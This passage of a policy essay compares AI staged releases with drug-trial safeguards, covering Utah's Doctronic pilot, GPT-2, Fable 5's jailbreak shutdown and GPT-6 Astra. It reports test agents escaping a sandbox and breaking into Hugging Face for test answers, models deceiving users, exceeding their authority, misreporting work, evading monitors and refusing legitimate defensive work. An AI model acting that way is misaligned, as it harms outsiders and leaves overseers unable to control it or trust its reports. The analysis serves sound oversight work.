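The state made several changes after the criticism. It arranged for an outside party to check Doctronic's data, published results and set up a working group with the medical board. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, sets out further proposals:

- Flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, should come off the list, along with any similar drugs.
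- Before renewing the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban or the anti-clotting drug clopidogrel, the system should ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned surgery. A worrying answer should send the case to a doctor, and patients should have current laboratory results on file and regular medical visits.
- Patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and see a doctor at about day 90.
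- The system should never renew short courses of steroids on its own.
- Doctronic should delete its claim that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and should not apply its cap on damages to renewals in the pilot. The cap was $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater.

The state's later slides confirm that one drug, flecainide, came off the list and that the liability terms changed. The drug's history supports the board's complaint about consultation. The experts who reviewed the list before launch left flecainide on it, and the state proposed removing the drug only after members of the medical and pharmacy boards objected in public.

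The memorandum also discusses whether Doctronic should have to see a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not their kidney function, blood pressure or reasons for stopping a drug. The state decided against a strict requirement, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no regular primary care provider and might be excluded. Instead, Doctronic should encourage patients to share their records or accept a free remote appointment, and should note the reason if they decline.

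The state defends this choice by pointing out that ordinary renewals are often hasty too. Doctors may approve a queue of requests with little review, and Utah's pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. Comparing the system with ordinary practice is fair, and critics of AI sometimes compare it instead with an ideal doctor that few patients have. The state also concedes in its memorandum that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers. It claims that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which full records matter most, but this is harder to accept, because in the same document it asks for laboratory results before the system renews several drugs on that list.

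The potential benefit is large but uncertain. The state cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, but that includes people who cannot afford the drug, whom a faster renewal won't help. About three months in, the state did not have robust evidence of benefit and had scheduled most measurements of it for later phases. Without a comparison group, the state will struggle to tell whether the system improves adherence or attracts organised people who would have renewed on time anyway.

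### Expansion before phase two

Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in phase one after about seven months. The agreement ran for 12 months from its signing in October 2025 and allowed one extension of up to 12 more months, which Doctronic needed to continue past October 2026.

The wider programme has moved much faster. By June, the state had approved a pilot in which another company, Legion Health, would renew prescriptions for some psychiatric drugs. Doctronic was discussing expansion to Arizona and Wyoming, and Pavelle hoped eventually to add injectable drugs for diabetes and weight loss. The state also asked the medical board to help it evaluate about 40 new proposals. By October, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) was describing pilots by two more companies, Nolla and August AI, and the involvement of two large health systems, Intermountain and University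 of Utah Health.

Some of these companies may have better evidence than Doctronic had at the start. But the 250-patient limit applies only to Doctronic, and the state set no limit on how many pilots it could approve while the first was under review. When the state approved Legion's pilot, Doctronic's system had not reached the phase in which it could renew a prescription without a doctor's approval.

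## Limited releases of frontier AI models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.6

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. Unlike Doctronic's system, which does one job in one state, it can do thousands of jobs for anyone with an account, including people who want to cause harm. Their victims may never have used the model, so this is a risk to third parties, like the risk of a pig virus spreading from a transplant patient to other people. Since 2019 some developers have tried to limit this risk through staged release, in which they first give a model to a small group, or publish a weaker version, and widen access later.

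A staged release can be a staged evaluation, with a stage gate before each expansion of access. It can also be only staged access, where some people get the model early for another reason, such as to give defenders time to prepare or to satisfy a government. Staged access may prevent a lot of harm, but it doesn't by itself show whether the wider release will be safe.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019. The model was trained on text from 8 million web pages to predict the next word, and it could continue a given opening for several paragraphs. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that the company would withhold this version because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. OpenAI released only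 the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, and said it was not sure the decision was right.

It released the other three models over the next nine months: one with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the checks OpenAI made between releases. Staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Four partner research institutions studied the model, including its larger, unreleased versions. They looked at whether readers believed its text, whether extremists could use it, what biases it had, and whether software could detect its output.

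The monitors found people discussing misuse, but most of them seemed to know little about the technology, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Nobody seemed to be writing code for a spam or propaganda campaign. Solaiman and colleagues conceded that a government or a skilled criminal group could have been working undetected.

The partners' results were more worrying. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and got consistent propaganda for four ideologies. At Cornell, 72% of one group of readers found selected GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI's best detector recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, but that accuracy is too low when few posts come from the model. Suppose 1 in 100 posts does, and the detector classifies 95% of both kinds correctly. In 10,000 posts, it would catch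 95 of the 100 fakes but also flag 495 posts written by people, so only about one in six flagged posts would be fake. OpenAI thought a detector in real use would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

Up to this point, GPT-2's release resembles a dose escalation, with model size as the dose, except that OpenAI never set a stage gate. In May it listed the factors it had weighed, including how easily people could use each version, how soon others would copy it, and any evidence of misuse, but it attached no threshold to any of them. In August it said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plan to release the full model, but it didn't specify what would be enough.

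The Cornell results show why a threshold would have helped. In August, OpenAI treated readers' trust in the text as a reason for caution. By November, Cornell had scored the three larger versions for credibility, at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI treated the small gain from the third version to the fourth as a reason to release the fourth. Both readings are reasonable, but a developer who compares each version only with the previous one can accept a large total increase in credibility through a series of small ones. A maximum set in advance, like the one in the European drug-trial guideline, would prevent this.

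Like the monkey tests of TGN1412, the small versions also gave weak evidence about the risks of the large one, because propagandists have little use for a model that writes badly. OpenAI partly solved this problem by letting its partners study the full model before releasing it to the public.

A drug trial can stop dosing, but OpenAI could not take back a version once people had downloaded its parameters. It could only withhold the next one, and withholding parameters requires good security. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through its own servers, and the parameters leaked 12 days later.

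### The objections in 2019

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that academics who studied language software reacted largely negatively to GPT-2's limited release. Some thought the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity.

Hugh Zhang made a more careful case in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang accepted that restricting access is the only protection against destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons. But he argued that deceptive technologies lose most of their power once everyone knows about them, as doctored photographs did, so wide release is a defence. If OpenAI wanted a delay to let the public catch up, Zhang thought it should commit to a date.

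Others pointed out that the model was easy to copy. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it. Vanya Cohen, one of the people who replicated it, said in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed work on countermeasures more than it slowed replication. Chip Huyen, an engineer at the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed that GPT-2 was too easy to copy for a staged release to help much, but thought the precedent might be useful.

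Huyen's view has held up well. The nine-month delay probably prevented little harm, because the model wasn't very dangerous and determined people could build it themselves. By November other developers had already released larger models, and OpenAI completed the last stage partly to give the field a full example. But OpenAI published its evidence, doubts and reasons at every step, which did not always happen with the later releases.

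### Mythos Preview and the head start for defenders

By 2026 the main worry was hacking. On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. The company gave it to about 50 organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could search their own code first. The programmer Simon Willison supported the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026), and reported that Anthropic did not plan to make this model generally available and meant to try out new safeguards on a weaker one.

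Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in June that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards.

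This was staged access, and the case for it is strong. Defenders and attackers use the same ability, so it matters who gets it first. Suppose the model finds a software flaw in a day and the maintainers need a month to fix it. If everyone gets the model at once, attackers have about a month to exploit the flaw. If the maintainers get it two months early, they can fix the flaw before attackers find it. Treating some patients before others has no comparable benefit, because early patients make a drug safer for later ones only through what doctors learn.

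A head start can still have a stage gate, though a different one from a drug trial's. By June, checking, reporting and fixing flaws took longer than finding them, and attackers can still exploit a known flaw until it is fixed. The natural measure for the gate is therefore the share of serious flaws that maintainers have fixed. Anthropic's June announcement gave the number of flaws found but did not set a share that had to be fixed before access widened.

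The company required highly robust safeguards against misuse before general release. On 2 June it said that, as far as it knew, no developer had yet built such safeguards. One week later it released a model of this class to the public.

### The June executive order

Also on 2 June, President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave federal agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The government would help choose those partners.

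News reports often described this as 30 days before public release. Under the order's wording, the public might wait much longer, because trusted partners get access first. On its face, the order offers the government time to examine a model and gives selected defenders a head start. It sets no result that a model must achieve, and it rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence.

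Officials had reason to worry, because a model that is good at hacking can endanger hospitals, banks and water companies that never bought it. The order directs agencies to help small operators of this kind get defensive tools. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for alarming Washington about Mythos but conceded there was "some truth" in the warnings, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

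### Fable 5 goes offline

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Before launch, people from the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private firms and Anthropic itself spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards.

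Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic not to provide either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department's letter gave no details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence.

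The concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive passed the findings to the Treasury Secretary, and that the order came after about 24 hours of scrambling.

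Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company then gave the same tasks to older and weaker models. Many found the same flaws, and every model tested, including one of Anthropic's smallest, could write the same demonstration. The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extremely strong.

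On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* links the decision to Anthropic's security commitments, which included giving the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

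Stopping first and investigating later can be the right policy, as it would have been in Rennes. But shutting down Fable 5 was much more disruptive than postponing a morning's doses would have been, because Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people, some of whom used it to defend their systems. The order was also badly matched to the danger, because it applied to users by nationality and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak.

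The comparison with other models, the kind that exposed the ASR hip's problems, should probably have come before the order. It suggested that this jailbreak added very little danger to what was already available. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose. The government may have had information it did not disclose, which nobody outside can check.

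Anthropic has since proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to score jailbreaks on four points:

- how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it
- how easily people can find out about it

Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. The scoring scheme could become a stopping rule if it had agreed scores and an agreed response to each. At the end of June it was still a draft, and it committed Anthropic to immediate countermeasures only for the most severe class.

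### GPT-5.6 Sol and its 20 customers

OpenAI was ready to launch a new model while Fable 5 was offline. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 Sol and two cheaper models to about 20 customers, at the government's request. OpenAI did not name the customers, but its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as trusted partners whose participation the company had "shared with the government". ABC News reports that the administration approved the customers, and Constantin's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (2026) adds that it approved them one by one.

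According to Quartz (2026), CAISI evaluated the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer CAISI's questions. OpenAI released the model more widely in July. Quartz also notes that choosing a list of customers with the government went beyond the voluntary review in the June order, and that the framework for that review did not yet exist.

Before the preview, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 processor-hours on automated attempts to find jailbreaks that work across many requests, and hired outside experts to look for others. It also tested Sol against its own threshold for critical hacking ability. In tests on two web browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack by itself, so OpenAI judged that it fell below the threshold. The threshold was a stage gate, though OpenAI both set it and judged the result. Sol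 passed this gate before the preview began, so the gate could not determine when the preview should end.

OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards stopped misuse and whether legitimate users could still get their work done. Twenty trusted customers can answer the second question quite well, because they will complain if the safeguards block ordinary programming, but they can tell OpenAI very little about misuse. If 1 user in 100,000 would try to use the model for an attack, a random sample of 1,000 users, or 50 per customer, would have about a 1% chance of including even one attacker. Among 100 million users, there would be about 1,000. In fact, the government and OpenAI chose customers they trusted, which weakens the test for misuse just as it would weaken a drug trial to enroll only people known to tolerate the drug.

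Expert attackers have to supply the missing evidence, and they continued their work during the preview. But they can do that work without any customers, so it is a better reason for a delay than for a release limited to 20 customers. Limiting customers also does not help contain a model during its developer's own tests, which was the concern with GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI complied with the arrangement but objected to it. It did not want government approval of customers to become the long-term norm, because this keeps the best tools from ordinary users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It accepted the preview as the quickest way to a broad release while officials worked out a repeatable process. OpenAI has a commercial interest in selling to everyone, but it has a point about defenders, because Glasswing reached about 200 organisations and Anthropic itself thought hundreds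 of thousands would probably need such tools.

### Who decided, and on what ground

| | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had access first | The public, to the smallest version; research partners, to larger ones | About 50 organisations, then about 150 more | The public, for three days | About 20 customers |
| How long the limit lasted | Nine months | From April, with no general release planned | 18 days offline | From 26 June until July |
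| What anyone measured | Signs of misuse, credibility, bias, detection | Software flaws found | Whether safeguards blocked the reported jailbreak | Hacking ability, resistance to jailbreaks, effect on normal work |
| Who widened access | OpenAI | Anthropic | The Commerce Department | OpenAI, after federal review |
| Published ground | Little sign of misuse; small gain in credibility | Protecting critical software | A general statement from Lutnick; Anthropic's account of its new classifier | No threshold announced when the preview began |
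| Main purpose | Evaluation, without a fixed gate | Head start for defenders | Repair after a complaint | Satisfying the government, with some evaluation |

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complains in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026) that nobody knows what made the 2026 models too dangerous to release or what later made them safe enough. Londoño opposes drug-style approval for AI, but argues that it would at least tie decisions to specific risks, with published reasons and a chance to appeal. Londoño also argues that the voluntary review has in effect become a licensing system, because companies have seen what may happen if they decline.

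"Licensing in disguise" may overstate the intention, since the government acted against Fable 5 after a specific complaint and the order expressly disclaims licensing. But the phrase describes the effect on companies fairly well. OpenAI agreed to limit its customers two weeks after its main rival lost two products overnight.

Rasser reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point, and wants a new agency with legal powers to review models and order proportionate remedies. Without one, he argues, a private company's untested claim can decide what the public may use. Politics can also influence such decisions, or appear to. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after the company sought limits on how the military used its models. The legal basis for the June order is also disputed. It is unsettled whether a foreigner's use of a model on an American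 server counts as an export, since the software never leaves the country. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. So a security analyst, a libertarian critic and the company that lost most from the order all ask for statutory rules, though they would disagree about how strict to make them.

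### The review since the summer

The order's 60-day deadline fell on 1 August. Three days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies went to Washington to review a draft of the framework. Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the White House had no plans to publish it and would share the details only with companies that might take part. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the same difficulty that Glasswing tried to manage: a model that strengthens defences can also make sophisticated attacks easier.

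Some secrecy is justified, because if the NSA published its exact test questions, developers could train their models to do well on them, and attackers would learn which abilities worry the agency most. A secret test can still be a proper stage gate if officials set the pass mark beforehand and someone independent checks that they applied it. But officials could protect the questions and still publish how many models they had reviewed, how long each review took, what kinds of ability they tested and how many models they held back. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a model was released because it passed a demanding test or because its maker negotiated well.

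Independence also matters for the early users. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral board choose who gets a model during a staged release, because auditors picked by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. In June 2026 the government had a say in choosing the early users, which might have removed that fear, but it was looking for customers it could trust with a hacking tool, and such customers have no duty to publish anything.

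Anthropic has meanwhile made restricted access a lasting arrangement. On 6 October, it announced that security professionals could apply for one of three tiers, each with fewer blocks than the public gets, and that Glasswing's members would move into one of them (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The tiers cover Claude Mythos 5.1 and future models. This works more like a prescription than a trial, since access depends on who the user is and what they need. That seems sensible for an ability that will still be dangerous in the wrong hands after testing is finished.

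## GPT-6 Astra and the risk from testing itself

A staged release protects outsiders only if the model cannot reach them before the first stage begins. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. At the time, OpenAI was preparing GPT-6 Astra, which was better at hacking than any model it had released. Over the next four months, OpenAI paused some training, slowed Astra's development and released Astra with restrictions. It also cancelled Astra's successor and released the model after that one.

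### The July tests

OpenAI measures a model's hacking ability before release to learn which safeguards the model needs. For these tests it turned off the safeguards in customers' versions, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could do the task. The models worked as agents, taking many steps on their own with software tools. They were confined to an environment cut off from the internet, but OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that they had got out.

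OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to reach the internet and message one another, although OpenAI had permitted neither. They then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test, and obtained some private data. They also used other people's accounts on four more services. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using, also took part.

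The test itself made cheating more likely. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents rarely gave up on a task that seemed impossible, and some turned to riskier methods instead. The break-in didn't improve their scores. Many agents already had an answer that would have counted, but carried on because they misjudged how OpenAI graded the test.

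Most AI testing resembles animal studies of a drug, but an agent with software tools can directly affect people outside the laboratory. Each run of the July test therefore exposed people to risk, including Hugging Face's staff and users, who had never agreed to take part. For a model like this, the first stage of evaluation begins when the developer first lets it use tools, which may be months before release. Agents had first reached the internet without permission in May, during training.

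OpenAI missed an early chance to stop the tests. One of its teams noticed some of the forbidden activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in early July did not know how much that activity mattered. Staff closed the security gap they knew about, rebuilt the affected system and resumed the tests. Within days the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Biotrial made a similar mistake in Rennes when it gave the next morning's doses before finding out why the first volunteer was ill.

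OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. By then Hugging Face had found the intrusion on its own and announced it publicly. OpenAI already had software that monitors a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. This could have shortened the delay, but OpenAI wasn't running it on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used the incident to improve its monitoring when it made the estimate.

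Since then OpenAI has adopted something close to a stopping rule. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. They should stop even if they have no explanation. In that respect the rule is stricter than Europe's rule for drug trials, which requires dosing to stop only when somebody judges that the drug could have caused the reaction. There will be false alarms, but pausing a test does far less harm than another break-in would.

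### What a "Critical" rating requires

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in 2023, is the company's own policy on dangerous abilities. It sets High and Critical thresholds in several areas, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and AI that improves AI. OpenAI may still sell a model that crosses a threshold, but it must first protect against the danger. At this stage gate, OpenAI therefore has to measure what the model can do and judge whether the safeguards are good enough for it.

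According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached this level, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. It slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that fell short of stricter security rules. Acting on a suspicion was sensible, because only more testing could confirm the rating, and the July tests had already shown how much harm a test could do. On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to get that rating. In expert-led tests, Astra had found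 new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into complete attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol had found only some of the pieces of such an attack in its own browser tests.

A Critical rating requires safeguards during development as well as before release, because as soon as OpenAI's staff start running the model, it might take harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI must also control misuse by criminals, which becomes likely mainly after release.

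OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, lists OpenAI's precautions for using the model internally. The company encrypted stored copies of Astra and limited who could access them. Software monitored every use of the model and could page staff who had the power to stop the work. New versions had to pass alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, before staff could use them. OpenAI then restricted access for an initial period before offering Astra more widely inside the company as a programming agent. Employees were in effect the first group in the trial, and OpenAI used what it learned from them to design the monitoring for customers.

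OpenAI decides for itself whether the safeguards are sufficient. It named two internal bodies that would review the July incident under the framework, its Safety Advisory Group and its Safety and Security Committee. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated the models' behaviour in July, but they examined the incident, not Astra's release. OpenAI also voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

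The framework defines the danger much more precisely than what counts as an adequate safeguard. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence meets that standard. OpenAI also had a financial interest in that conclusion. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company sees selling its models for defence against hackers as a critical source of revenue.

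### Which stops were real halts

OpenAI's response to the incident was partly a halt and partly a delay. A halt ends only when somebody meets a condition, so it may never end, while a delay ends after some time regardless of what anyone has learned.

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | Halt or delay |
|---|---|---|
| The research model behind most of the July activity | OpenAI deactivated it | Halt |
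| Some frontier training, including some of Astra's | Two weeks | Short delay, used to improve security |
| A large training run for future versions of Astra | Until 28 August | Halt, until new safety and security requirements were in place |
| Some smaller experimental runs | Still on hold on 1 September | Halt, at least until then |
| Astra's public release | A few weeks | Delay, followed by a judgement that the safeguards sufficed |

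On 26 August OpenAI wrote that the large training run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment, and two days later it restarted the run. OpenAI may have been close to finishing that work when it wrote the announcement. But it had not published the result it was waiting for, so outsiders can't check whether it restarted the run because of the evidence or because it didn't want to wait any longer. The restart also came four days before OpenAI announced that the current version of Astra was Critical, although it had been preparing for that possibility for three weeks.

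A developer that stops gives competitors an advantage if they carry on. Axios reports that Anthropic had once committed to pausing the training of models it could not control, and withdrew the commitment in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones continued, the world might end up less safe. This is a serious objection to a long pause by a single company, but a much weaker one to a stop of a few weeks, which gives competitors only a small advantage and, in this case, followed an actual break-in.

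### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to customers in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme, with other paying users to follow within days, according to FOX Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. A few days is too short to learn much from the first group. The restriction on hacking was more substantial, because only a small set of testers got Astra's full abilities, including the American government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI planned to widen that access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration", but again gave no numerical threshold.

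OpenAI's main figure for misuse risk was that Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed hacking requests in jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ordinary users' requests would give very different results. According to the system card, attacking AI models wrote the prompts in OpenAI's standard jailbreak tests to beat earlier GPT models. If the 91.5% comes from those tests, as seems likely, the comparison favours Astra, because nobody had yet tailored the prompts to its weaknesses. OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in Astra's training.

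Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. OpenAI also uses classifiers that check requests and a team that looks for abusive accounts. The refusal rate therefore describes one layer of protection, which would be weak without the others.

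To check whether Astra would act without permission, OpenAI built a test based on the July incident. It chose the hardest tasks, some of them impossible, and placed decoy targets in a simulated environment, so that a model could attack a decoy instead of solving its task. The usual safeguards recorded what happened but did not intervene. GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

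The difference between the two models is too large to be luck, but zero attempts in testing doesn't mean the true rate is zero. If a developer ran 200 such tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, or 1,500 attempts in 100,000 equally difficult tasks. OpenAI also designed the test around an accident it already understood, and the next accident may look different. The setting matters too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to attack infrastructure in these tasks could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get.

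Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". The caution is correct, but it would have been more useful before the release.

A broader test gave a less perfect result. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 programming tasks from inside the company, in which Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol's. The simulation is probably a better guide to everyday use than the decoys, and it suggests that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol but still misbehaves. OpenAI also said that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to.

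These safeguards also do harm when they are too strict. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including defence against hackers. Hugging Face already had this problem in July, when it tried to use Anthropic's models against the intruding agents. Forlini reports that the models refused to help and that Hugging Face turned to an open-source Chinese model instead.

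### GPT-6.1 Astra and what came after

On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). She said it was too deceptive and went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them first. She also said it had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two evaluations, one on staying within its authority and one on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

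Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably expensive, and it was the only time a gate in Astra's history stopped a finished product. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model was expected to be much better at working without human help. Exceeding its authority and misreporting its actions would do the most damage in that kind of work, because nobody is watching each step. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests, before any customer had the model, and gave up a launch that was only weeks away.

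The cancellation applied to only one model in the generation. On 26 October OpenAI published a safety report on a related model, GPT-6.1 Terra. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether Terra attacks decoys, respects warnings and deceives users.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the main points of OpenAI's safety report. The new Astra is again Critical for cybersecurity and is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI described its safeguards as the strongest it had yet applied. It also found that the model resisted jailbreaks less well than before, and it changed which high-risk requests the model refuses.

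On most alignment tests, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work, and it was better at evading the monitors in some tests. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, partly because the new model shows more signs of detecting when it is being tested. That worry seems reasonable, but it doesn't show that the model behaves worse in actual use.

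The omitted obstacles are harder to reconcile with the September decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its actions less honestly than GPT-6 Astra did, then released a model that was also worse in at least one way at reporting on its work. The second decline may have been much smaller, or OpenAI may have judged that other safeguards made up for it. OpenAI's main points compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra and do not explain what the company changed after cancelling GPT-6.1. If OpenAI published all three models' scores on the two evaluations that Jain cited, along with the score it requires, outsiders could see whether it had fixed the problem or lowered its standard.

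## Which medical practices carry over to AI

OpenAI's release of Astra had a small first group, gates and at least one halt, all of which have counterparts in medicine. But a medical safeguard works only under certain conditions. Treating one volunteer first would probably have limited the harm from TGN1412, which appeared within hours, but not the harm from fialuridine, which took three months to appear. A developer who borrows a safeguard needs to know which conditions it depends on and whether the AI system meets them.

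| Practice | Condition it rests on | AI uses that meet it | AI uses that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small first exposure | Harm appears before use widens, and stays with the people exposed | Prescription renewals, for side effects that appear quickly | Agents that can attack outsiders during testing |
| Raising the dose in steps | Developers can measure the dose, and less of it is safer | An agent's permissions and working time | Published parameters, which anyone can use without limit |
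| Stopping rule | Someone can stop the exposure, and stopping ends the harm | Models on the developer's own servers | Models people have downloaded |
| Independent review | The reviewer sees the results and gains nothing from a launch | A clinical trial with an outside safety board | A developer's review of its own model |
| Comparison group | People use both options at once, and someone measures the same outcome for both | An assistant that only some clinicians have | Rare attacks by criminals |
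| Registry | Someone counts every use and can trace a harm to the product | A developer's own logs, in part | Public lists of incidents |
| Borrowed evidence | The risk comes from something both products share | A small change to a narrow system | A new ability |

### Four kinds of dose

A drug trial raises one dose, in milligrams. An AI system has at least four, and a developer can raise each of them separately.

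| Kind of dose | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
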